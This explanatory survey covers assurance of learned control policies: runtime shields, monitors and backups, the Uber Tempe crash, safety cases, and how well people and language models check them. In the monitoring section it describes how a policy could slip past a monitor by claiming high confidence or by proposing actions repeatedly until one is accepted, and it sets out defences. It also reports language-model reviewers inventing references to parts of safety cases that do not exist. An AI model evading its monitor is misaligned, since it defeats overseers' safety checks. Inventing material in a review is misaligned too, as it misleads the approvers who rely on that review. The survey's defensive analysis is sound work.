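Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 27.5 metres ahead. The backup brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The policy's action is to hold its speed. Every tenth of a second, the shield does the following:

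1. It calculates where the policy's action would take the car. Here the car would move 2 metres, leaving 25.5 metres.
2. It simulates the backup from that position. The car would stop half a metre short of the lorry.
3. Because the backup could recover, the shield lets the action through.

At the next step, holding speed would leave only 23.5 metres, so the shield rejects the action and brakes immediately. The car still has 25.5 metres, which the previous check showed to be enough. The same reasoning applies at every step, so a car that starts in a safe state never reaches a position from which the backup would fail. The policy gets control back as soon as one of its actions passes the check.

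The shield counts a simulation that reaches its time limit as a failure. Stopping from 20 metres per second takes 25 steps, so with a limit of 20 steps the shield would brake even on an empty road, which is safe but not very useful.

Bastani's safety proof assumes that the shield has the location of every obstacle and an exact model of the physics. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, it will hit the lorry at about 22 miles per hour.

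### Changing the action as little as possible

A safety filter adjusts the policy's action instead of replacing it. At each step it chooses the action u that minimises

‖u − u_policy‖², subject to u being safe

where u_policy is the policy's own choice. The safety requirement is usually a barrier condition like those in the previous section. A simple version for a drone limits its speed towards an obstacle, in metres per second, to its distance from the safety margin in metres. If the policy commands 5 metres per second towards an obstacle and the margin is 3 metres away, the filter reduces that speed to 3 and leaves any sideways motion alone.

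Hirshberg, Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Safety Considerations in Deep Control Policies with Safety Barrier Certificates Under Uncertainty*, built such a filter for simulated drone racing. The drone estimates each gate's position from camera images, so they enlarged the gate's frame to cover every position it could have within the assumed error. This works only if the error has a limit, which it doesn't when the camera misses a gate altogether.

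*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between the two designs. Filters can cause chattering, a rapid back-and-forth in the commands. Simplex restricts the policy to the region where engineers have certified the backup, which may be much smaller than the actual safe region. Jäger and colleagues enlarge the certified region by switching between several backups. Their monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. An approver needs the worst-case time because the machine keeps moving during the calculation.

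### What the approver has to check

With a monitor and backup in place, the approver no longer has to show that the policy itself is almost never unsafe. The main questions are now how often the monitor misses an unsafe action and how often the backup fails. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the policy, but they point out that the safety check doesn't get harder as the policy gets more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the policy changes.

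For the hazards that the monitor covers, harm can happen in only two ways, so

P(harm) ≤ P(unsafe action and silent monitor) + P(monitor triggers and backup fails)

Suppose the policy takes one unsafe action per 1,000 hours. On its own, it could cause harm up to 1,000 times per million hours. If a monitor misses one in 1,000 of these actions, the missed actions cause harm at most once per million hours. If the backup controller fails one in 1,000 times it takes over, and the monitor raises no false alarms, backup failures add at most about one more harm, for a total of about two per million hours.

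The monitor's miss rate is hard to measure. By the rule of three, showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 unsafe actions with no misses. This policy would need three million hours to produce that many. Developers therefore have to create unsafe actions in a simulator or by introducing faults, and these actions may be easier to detect than real ones.

This calculation also depends on the version of the policy. If an update makes unsafe actions ten times as common, missed actions become ten times as common too, or more if the new errors are harder to detect. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, give a bound that holds for any policy, even one designed to cause harm:

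P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σε + η

Γ is the chance that the machine's true state is ever outside the monitor's estimated range of possible states. Σε is the sum, over all steps, of the chance that the monitor permits an action that is unsafe somewhere in that range. η is the chance that the guarantees established at design time, including those about the backup, fail. An approver who wants to accept future versions without a new safety argument needs a bound like this one.

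Approving a policy together with a monitor and a backup controller requires that the policy cannot bypass the monitor. Wan and colleagues warn against skipping the monitor's check when the policy reports high confidence, since a bad policy could report high confidence every time.

A less obvious problem arises when the policy can keep proposing actions until the monitor accepts one. Suppose the monitor wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions. If every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50. To solve this, Wan and colleagues have the monitor first calculate the whole set of permitted actions and limit the chance that the set contains any unsafe action.

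### When the policy and monitor fail together

The figure of two cases per million hours depends on the monitor catching the errors this policy makes. Suppose the policy and monitor share a camera, and 10% of the policy's unsafe actions happen because glare hides an obstacle. The monitor can't detect that obstacle either, so its miss rate rises from 0.1% to about 10%. Missed actions now cause harm up to 100 times per million hours. The monitor could still have had a miss rate of 0.1% in a test with good images.

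A second copy of the monitor would not help. *GURU* (2026) reports that the main concern about shared causes of failure in nuclear plants is software faults that affect every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends different algorithms or types of sensor for learned systems. Different designs can still share a weakness. A camera and a laser scanner may both perform badly in heavy fog, and two teams may overlook the same hazard.

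An approver can look for shared causes of failure by listing everything the policy, monitor and backup have in common, such as sensors, maps, computers, power supplies and training data. Testers can then disable or corrupt each item and see whether the backup still takes over. To rule out a 10% miss rate, they need to test 29 realistic unsafe actions without a miss, which is far easier than demonstrating a rate of one in 1,000.

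### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Some monitors detect unfamiliar conditions instead of a specific danger. A typical detector scores how unusual a camera image is compared with the training images and triggers when the score passes a limit. If a policy was trained to drive only in dry weather, the detector might hand control to the backup controller when it starts to snow.

The scores a detector uses to flag unfamiliar inputs can be badly wrong. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that networks trained to model photos of animals and vehicles gave higher typicality scores to pictures of house numbers than to new photos of animals and vehicles. An approver should therefore ask for the detector's miss rate on each unfamiliar condition that matters, such as snow, smoke or a damaged lens.

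In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer use a monitor to check whether the machine is moving as their verified model predicts. As long as it is, the policy may choose only from actions they have proved safe. If the model predicts that a car will brake at 8 metres per second squared, for example, the car should slow by 0.8 metres per second in a tenth of a second. If it slows by only 0.2, the road may be icy, and the calculated stopping distance is too short.

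Detecting an unfamiliar condition is useful only if the backup controller can handle it. Here, the monitor detects the condition only after the car has started to slide. The proof no longer applies then, and Fulton and Platzer's controller may take any action while it tries to return to conditions the model covers.

### The cost of false alarms

A monitor makes so many checks that even a tiny false alarm rate matters. At ten checks a second, it makes 36 million in 1,000 hours. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, there will be about 36 false alarms in that time. If the policy takes one unsafe action every 1,000 hours, that is about 36 false alarms for every unsafe action.

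Each false alarm puts the backup in control, and the backup can fail. In the earlier example, it failed one time in 1,000. A sudden stop on a busy road might well go wrong that often, because the driver behind may not react in time. At that rate, the 36 extra triggers per 1,000 hours would add 36 cases of harm per million hours, far more than the one caused by missed actions.

Developers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more unsafe actions. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on how well any monitor can do when two situations look similar but need different decisions:

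miss rate + rate of needless refusals + δ ≥ 1

δ measures how different the sensor readings are in the two situations, from 0 if their distributions are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Suppose the two situations are an empty lane and a lane blocked by an unlit trailer. If δ is 0, a monitor that lets the car continue in 99% of empty lanes will also let it continue in 99% of blocked lanes. If δ is 0.9, the monitor will still let it continue in at least 9% of blocked lanes. Better software can't overcome this limit, so the developer would need better sensors or a speed at which the car is safe in both situations.

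### When no safe state is reachable

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. A car can stop before hitting an obstacle only if its speed is at most √(2ad), where a is its braking rate and d is its distance from the obstacle. The monitor has to act before the car exceeds that speed, which it can't do if the obstacle first appears closer than the car's stopping distance.

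Some machines can't stop safely. For an aeroplane in flight, Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in clear airspace as a safe state. The landing controller's backup might climb away from the runway and circle, but this requires fuel and working engines. An approver should ask under what conditions no safe state is reachable, how often those conditions occur, and what the backup does then. Even when a collision is certain, braking hard is usually worthwhile because a slower impact does less harm.

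### A person as the backup

Companies that test automated cars often rely on a human safety driver as the backup. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on its investigation, includes a detailed timeline.

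| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the system classified the pedestrian as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternated between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The system changed the classification to "bicycle" and predicted no conflict |
| 1.5 | The system changed it to "other" and planned to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | The system changed it back to "bicycle", recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
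| 0.2 | The system sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The safety driver took the wheel, at 39 miles per hour |

Every time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of where the pedestrian had been, so it couldn't detect that the pedestrian was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to handle people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them. The emergency check used the same classifications and predicted paths as normal driving, so errors in them affected both.

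Uber had programmed the one-second suppression of braking because it worried about false alarms. The safety driver got no alert when the suppression began. After that second, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking at the system's maximum from 1.2 seconds before the impact would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 miles per hour if the brakes had reached full force at once. But the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would have been about 35 miles per hour.

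The car had another possible backup, Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off in automated mode. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

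The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The driver looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including from about six seconds to one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Uber assumed that the safety driver would be attentive. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second person in each car. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in less than a year. The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. *Safety engineering, role responsibility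 and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) argues that a common method of hazard analysis would have missed several of the roles and causes the NTSB identified.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sound a warning when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also stopped suppressing emergency braking and left Volvo's system switched on.

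A human backup differs from other backups because its chance of failing depends on how good the policy is. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. Suppose a policy needs rescuing once every 100 hours and the safety driver fails to react one time in 20. A needed rescue is then missed once every 2,000 hours. If an update makes the policy five times as reliable, but the driver relaxes and fails to react one time in four, that rate is unchanged. An approver should therefore ask how often safety drivers react in time after long uneventful shifts, because short drills with frequent faults will make them look more reliable than they are.

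## Combining the evidence in a safety case

An approver may have test results, a simulator study, a proof and an estimate of how often the monitor fails. Each covers only part of the question of whether the system is safe enough. In a safety case, the developer explains in writing how they fit together.

In a 2016 NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway trace the modern safety case approach to Britain in the 1970s. A government committee had found that detailed safety rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking and were often out of date soon after they took effect. Under the new approach, operators had to identify their own hazards, control them and explain why the controls were adequate.

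### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the brakes stop the aircraft within 900 metres". Evidence is something an approver can inspect, such as a test report. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Developers start with a top claim about the whole system and divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence.

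Many people draw the safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with rectangles for claims, parallelograms for arguments and circles for evidence. Real safety cases are long. The one for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Judges*).

### A short case for the landing controller

Suppose a developer's top claim is that version 12 of the landing controller lands unsafely less than once in 1,000 landings on runway A, by day, in winds of up to 20 knots. The developer argues that this follows from five smaller claims.

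| Claim | Evidence | How this step could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of an unsafe landing covers every serious hazard | Hazard analysis by pilots, engineers and airport staff | Nobody thought of a truck parked short of the runway |
| Version 12 lands unsafely less than once in 1,000 simulated landings | 3,000 simulated landings without a failure | The developer tested 40 versions and submitted the best |
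| The simulated weather matches runway A | Ten years of wind records | The wind gauge stands on the sheltered side of the airport |
| Landings that are safe in the simulator are safe in reality | 50 real landings, all safe, with simulated twins that were also safe | 50 landings are too few to reveal a rare failure |
| The aircraft runs the version that the developer tested | Matching digital fingerprints of the two files | The flight computer rounds numbers differently |

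The evidence that simulated results hold in reality is much weaker than the evidence from the 3,000 clean runs, so an approver who saw only those runs might be too confident. As explained earlier, 50 safe pairs leave an upper bound of 5.8% on the real failure rate, which is 58 times the limit in the top claim. The developer would have to fly many more real landings, make a more modest claim, or add a safeguard such as a monitor and a backup controller.

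### Safety cases for learned components

UL 4600 is an American safety standard for autonomous products, with Koopman as its main author. It requires a safety case and lists the topics the case has to cover, but doesn't set a maximum crash rate. For a learned component, the developer has to argue that the training and test data are good enough, that the component copes with variation in its inputs, and that later changes to it won't make the system unsafe.

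The University of York's AMLAS method gives developers a procedure for writing the part of the case about the learned component. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, describe a companion method, SACE, for the system as a whole. AMLAS has six stages, each of which produces evidence and a piece of the argument. For the landing controller, the developer would:

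1. state what the controller does and which of the aircraft's safety requirements depend on it;
2. turn these into requirements for the network, such as a maximum vertical speed at touchdown, including when there is glare on the camera;
3. show that the data cover the permitted runways and weather;
4. justify the choice of network and training method;
5. test the trained network on data that played no part in its development;
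6. test it in the aircraft and record any erroneous behaviour.

A developer can follow part of such a method and still produce a weak case. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a safety case for the software that predicts other road users' movements in Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. They used a version of AMLAS adapted for finished systems, which leaves out the stages on data, training and verification. They assumed that nobody had detected any erroneous behaviour and that every obstacle is either a vehicle or a pedestrian. They also required the average error in predicted positions to be at most 0.001 metres, which nobody can achieve for pedestrians.

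Two of the researchers then rated their draft on nine criteria, such as clarity and correct use of the notation. The average was 1.28 on a scale from 1 (very high) to 5 (very low). Odu and colleagues were trying out the method and did not intend their case to support an approval. But an approver should notice that it scored this well without any driving data.

Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, has published the outline of its safety case. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it. Three are that the vehicle is safe in normal operation, when something breaks, and under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. The other two are that the company finds and fixes safety problems and that it is trustworthy. Outsiders can check the outline for missing topics, but they would need the evidence behind it to judge whether the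 claims are true.

### Recording reasons for doubt

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a framework that requires developers to look for faults in their own safety cases. Developers record each possible fault as a defeater, a reason why a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence may be wrong.

Suppose a reviewer of the landing case writes, "All 50 real landings took place in calm air." This is an undercutting defeater, because it means the evidence no longer supports the claim that the simulator is right about gusts, though it doesn't show that the claim is false. If the reviewer instead found a gusty landing that was safe in the simulator and unsafe in reality, that would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the claim is false.

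The developer can rebut the defeater, perhaps with records showing that 20 of the landings were gusty. If the reviewer is right, the developer can fly more landings or limit the top claim to calm air. The last option is to leave the objection in the case as a residual doubt and ask the approver to accept it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that the case fails if nobody can remove or reduce a significant doubt. It also notes that Bloomfield and Rushby leave practitioners to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

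Some developers measure progress by counting defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that reports the number resolved out of the total, but points out that nobody has defined how much each resolved defeater should add to confidence. A developer who has resolved nine out of ten defeaters, but not the only serious one, could add 90 trivial ones, resolve them all and report 99 out of 100. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about superficial defeaters that inflate confidence, and recommends recording how serious each defeater is and why the developer dismissed it.

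### Turning a safety case into one number

The cost rule described earlier requires the probability q that the system meets the threshold. Test statistics can give a probability for one claim, but the top claim in the landing case depends on five. If an approver is 95% sure of each, the probability that all five are true is between 75% and 95%. If the approver is 99% sure of four and only 10% sure of the fifth, the probability that all five are true is at most 10%, although the average of the five probabilities is 81%.

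Researchers have proposed many formulas for combining such judgements. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of a conclusion from the probabilities of the things it depends on. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which treat a lack of evidence differently from evidence against a claim. One used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway looked for inputs that would make each technique give an implausible answer and found them for nine. For the other three, they had no suitable worked example to start from.

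In one published example, the developer is 85% confident that the list of hazards is complete, and the formula gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway changed only the 85%. Raising it to 99.9% gave 90.0% confidence in the system's safety. Lowering it to 0.1% gave 86.4%, so someone who had almost no trust in the list would apparently still be confident that the system was safe.

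Another technique gave different scores depending on how the developer counted hazards. Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 21 hazards and very poor evidence that the developer had eliminated one of them. The safety claim still scored 0.765 out of 1. They then described 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score fell to 0.079.

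Graydon and Holloway accept that a formula may be accurate in most cases even if it fails in a few extreme ones, but say that its supporters would have to show this with studies of real users. Only one technique came with an experiment, in which 31 students judged short arguments on a five-point scale. When students judged the same argument twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The formula's results differed from the students' answers by about the same amount, which is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same students' answers to set up the formula.

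*Certus* (2025), a newer language for calculating confidence, checks users' formulas against 12 rules for handling defeaters. These checks may prevent some absurd results, but they can't show that claims given 90% confidence are true nine times out of ten. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024).

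An approver who needs a value for q can at least add up the doubts about the individual claims. Five doubts of 5% each give the 75% minimum stated above, provided that the five claims together imply the top one. The result is only as good as the approver's judgement of each claim, but adding the doubts doesn't hide one very weak claim as averaging could.

### Does arguing for safety make people overlook danger?

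In 2011 the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. For example, an engineer who wants to show that the simulator is accurate may be satisfied with 50 calm landings, even though landings on a windy day would be more likely to reveal its errors.

In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Chris Hobbs (2015) writes that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. The software company BlackBerry QNX partly blames Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), because analysts using it look for an argument that the system is safe and have few ways to express doubt. The GSN standard now has an extension for recording challenges and defeated arguments, but this doesn't ensure that analysts look for them.

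The standard example of a failed safety case is the one that BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence prepared between 2001 and 2005 for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

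The inquiry is strong evidence that this kind of bias can make a safety case worthless. It is weaker evidence against safety cases in general, because Haddon-Cave blamed the way people had carried out this one. He recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases".

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the safety case method, but in *Safety Cases* they take criticism of it seriously. They reject the objection that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, because this is often untrue. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern and that it is reasonable to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The evidence that safety cases work is weak, they write, and consists largely of literature reviews, interviews and accounts of successful projects. But the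 same is true of most safety activities, so they think it is more useful to compare safety cases with alternatives such as detailed technical standards.

Habli and colleagues outline a study that would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a structured safety case, a list of hazards and their controls, and the usual DO-178C documents. Researchers would then count the safety events caused by software over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest that a clearer argument might make little difference for conventional wheel-braking software but reduce safety events for a system that taxis an aircraft autonomously. The reduction would be encouraging for people who approve learned policies, but it is still a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that the study would be expensive.

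There is very little controlled evidence on either side. Hobbs's experiment tested whether the notation influences the structure of the argument, and the experiment with 31 students tested a confidence formula. Neither was designed to test whether safety cases lead to better approvals or fewer accidents.

Interviews give some evidence of how writing a safety case might help. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 45 people and interviewed the nine who agreed. Seven said safety cases helped developers and assessors communicate. Three said the cases made developers think more rigorously, and one of these described noticing assumptions and then asking whether there was any evidence for them. Some worried that manufacturers could leave out important hazards.

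An approver can partly guard against bias by asking for a countercase, which Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend. In a countercase, people try to show that the system is unsafe. They will probably look harder for problems if they don't report to the manager who wants the system approved.

### Safety cases that language models write or review

Because safety cases take so long to write and check, researchers have tried giving some of the work to language models. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, found 14 publications on the idea, eight of which tested how well it worked. Six tested whether a model could reproduce something people had written, usually a small academic example that might have been in the model's training data. They concluded that nobody had shown that models could handle a full safety argument.

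Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared assurance cases written by GPT-4o with human-written ones. They report that GPT-4o recovered 99% of the human-written elements in one collection and 75% in another. But their formula sets no minimum similarity for a match, so these figures may largely reflect how many elements each case contains. The average similarity between the texts was only 0.04 in one collection and 0.10 in the other, where 1 means identical. The links between elements also agreed poorly, scoring 0.18 and 0.50 out of 1, but these scores depend on the same questionable matches.

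Yu and colleagues had four language models review four human-written safety cases, which produced 960 reviews. DeepSeek-R1 found that the case for a drug infusion pump had no evidence for its claim that the developer had dealt with overdoses. But reviews from all four models sometimes contained fabrications, such as references to parts of a case that didn't exist. The models' ratings agreed about as often as chance would predict. Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so they couldn't calculate an error rate.

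Such a list may be hard to produce, because experts disagree as well. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two experts' ratings of 171 defeaters written by a language model. The defeaters concerned a car's cruise control and the system that protects CERN's particle collider. The experts agreed in their ratings of 42 of the 75 explanations in the cruise control defeaters, or 56%, while chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement.

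The clearest error rates come from Bąba and Chudziak's *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026). They took 112 small diagrams of everyday arguments and planted one fault at a time, such as a missing entry or two claims that each support the other. Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed each of the 404 faulty diagrams three times. It found 93% to 100% of the faults in all three reviews, depending on the type of fault. It also objected to 11 of the 112 correct diagrams, and it changed its verdict between identical requests for 6.2% of the correct diagrams.

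These diagrams had between three and ten elements, whereas the cruise control case has 317. If a developer divided a case of that size into 50 correct pieces and the same error rate applied, the model would wrongly flag about five of them. The planted faults were also faults of form, which an ordinary program can find every time in about a millisecond. A program or model that checks only for these faults would pass the landing case, even though 50 real landings can't support its top claim.

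Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, so the older results probably understate what current models can do. But Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, raises the concern that people may produce good safety cases because they struggle with them, and a better model wouldn't resolve that. If engineers discover untested assumptions while writing, a developer who has a model write the safety case could end up with a better document but a poorer understanding of the aircraft. Graydon and Lehman add that supervising a model is a different task from writing the argument, and that we don't know how well people supervise.

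It is safer for engineers to write the case themselves and have a model search for defeaters. A mistaken objection then wastes some of their time, while a good one may reveal a hazard they had missed. If the model finds nothing, the approver still can't conclude that the case is sound.

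## What people detect when they inspect a policy

A safety case, a proof or a set of recorded landings helps an approver only if someone notices what is wrong with it, such as a bad manoeuvre or a rule that permits a crash. Researchers have tested how well people spot such faults, mostly with small games in which the correct answer is certain.

### Reading a formal rule

Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when. Suppose a robot in a grid game has to reach a goal within 30 steps without ever coming within one space of an opponent. A developer proposes this rule for its policy:

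G[0,20](d > 1) ∧ F[0,30](g = 0)

Here d is the distance to the nearest opponent and g is the distance to the goal. G ("globally") means that a condition holds throughout the interval in brackets, F ("finally") means that it holds at some moment in the interval, and ∧ means "and". The formula requires the robot to stay more than one space from every opponent for the first 20 steps and to be at the goal at some point in the first 30.

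The rule looks sensible but doesn't guarantee a win. A robot could obey it, walk into an opponent at step 25 and reach the goal at step 28. Someone who imagines the robot reaching the goal by step 15 won't notice the problem.

A proof can show that a policy obeys such a rule, but a person has to judge whether obeying it is enough. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave this task to 62 people, including some experts in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. In their capture-the-flag game, the blue team must fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding motionless red players. For each of 30 combinations of a map and a rule, participants chose whether every plan obeying the rule wins, some such plans lose, or no plan can obey the rule.

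Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. But half of the rules were valid, so someone who approved every rule would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to err towards approval, as they were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Some of those wrong answers would still have led to rejection, because only the chosen reason was wrong. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

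Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 people who knew formal methods tended to score somewhat better, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Unfamiliar symbols don't seem to be the main difficulty. Participants preferred rules translated into indented English but were not significantly more accurate with them. The rules are still complex in English. One published rule, which Siu and colleagues call a simple case, means roughly that if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, then the speed in the y direction must be at least 3.31 from 473 to 490; otherwise, y must drop below 10.54 at some point between 473 and 491.

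Researchers nevertheless often describe such rules as interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, and none had tested the claim on anyone besides the authors. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents decision trees that explain why a safety shield blocks an action, but leaves studying whether people understand them to future work.

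### Asking reviewers to produce examples

In a follow-up, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested whether people judge rules better when they have to draw examples first. Two groups had to draw three paths that obeyed a rule and won before approving it, or one path that obeyed it and lost before rejecting it. Software told one of these groups whether each path obeyed the rule, and the other got no feedback. A control group gave verdicts without drawing paths.

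| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The extra work nearly doubled the time but did not significantly improve accuracy. But the analysis leaves out 12 of the 55 participants, four who explained their reasoning aloud and eight who had effectively given up. That left only about 15 people in each group, so the results for examples with feedback are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 percentage points in accuracy to a gain of about 16.

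The overall accuracy of 65% is not evidence that participants in the second study did better than those in the first, because random guessing would score 50% in the second study, which offered two answers, and 33% in the first, which offered three. The rules in the second study were also longer. The bias towards approval did not clearly recur, since participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules.

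The paths people drew partly explain why drawing them didn't help more. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rule in question. When a rule was invalid, the people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than the people who rightly rejected it. This makes sense because a bad rule can permit many winning paths as well as losing ones, and three winning paths don't show whether the others win. Some people seem to have correctly rejected a rule because of a losing path that the rule forbade.

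One participant had a better strategy, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software generate them. In a game this simple, software could also check the rule by itself, because winning has an exact definition. Human judgement matters most for aims that nobody can define precisely, such as driving considerately. The researchers used winning as a stand-in for these aims.

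### When an explanation comes with the rule

Programmers have a similar problem with assertions, which are short statements in code that specify what must be true of a program's output. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. A language model wrote an assertion for it that compares only numbers with different values, so the assertion overlooks lists that contain the same number twice.

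In one study, 86 Python programmers judged whether assertions were correct. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Adding an explanation in English did not help overall. Explanations that misdescribed the assertion led to less accurate judgements than good explanations did, and made the programmers more confident than they were with no explanation.

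These figures suggest that a reviewer's approval may be only weak evidence that a specification is correct. Suppose an approver is 90% sure that a specification is correct and asks a reviewer who is as accurate as these programmers to check it. The reviewer would approve 74% of correct specifications and 51% of incorrect ones, so an approval multiplies the odds that the specification is correct by 0.74/0.51, or 1.45. That raises the approver's confidence from 90% to 93%. A rejection would lower it only to 83%.

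Three independent approvals would raise it to between 96% and 97%, but reviewers may all miss the same errors. Ten programmers who thought aloud during the task often compared each part of the assertion with the matching part of the documentation. That method can miss an error that appears only when someone tries an unusual input.

Careful review can find errors that a proof doesn't reveal. For *AuXSpec* (2026), a researcher experienced with the proof checker Lean compared 300 formal problems with their written descriptions, using a set question for each component. The review and the proof attempts together found 14 errors in the specifications. The review alone found nine of these, and in all nine cases the wrong statement already had a proof. The count excludes any errors that both the review and the proof attempts missed.

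### Showing the situations that matter most

Instead of reading rules, an approver can watch what the policy does. Most moments of a flight or drive are uneventful, so Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing people only the critical states, where the choice of action matters a great deal. They give two definitions. Under the first, a state s is critical if

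H(π(·|s)) < t

where H is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and t is a threshold that the researchers choose. Low entropy means that the policy strongly prefers a few actions. This definition doesn't work for a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, because its entropy is at the minimum everywhere and every state would count as critical.

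The second definition uses Q(s, a), a learned estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. A state is critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

Suppose a landing controller can raise the nose, hold it steady or lower it. Just above the runway, the estimated rewards for these actions are 80, 20 and −40, so the best action is 60 above the average. At 300 metres, they are 80, 79 and 78, and the difference is 1. If a state counts as critical when this difference exceeds 30, only the first state is critical.

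Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to different mistakes in a set of critical states. They divided 72 people recruited online into six groups. Five groups saw examples of a policy playing Pong, in which a paddle has to hit a ball. One of these groups saw a correct set, and another saw a set in which the paddle took a wrong action. A third saw a set with a critical state missing, which suggested that the policy would miss balls coming from above. The other two saw sets in which the policy treated an unimportant state as critical. The sixth group saw no examples and was told only that the policy "wins in 95% of cases".

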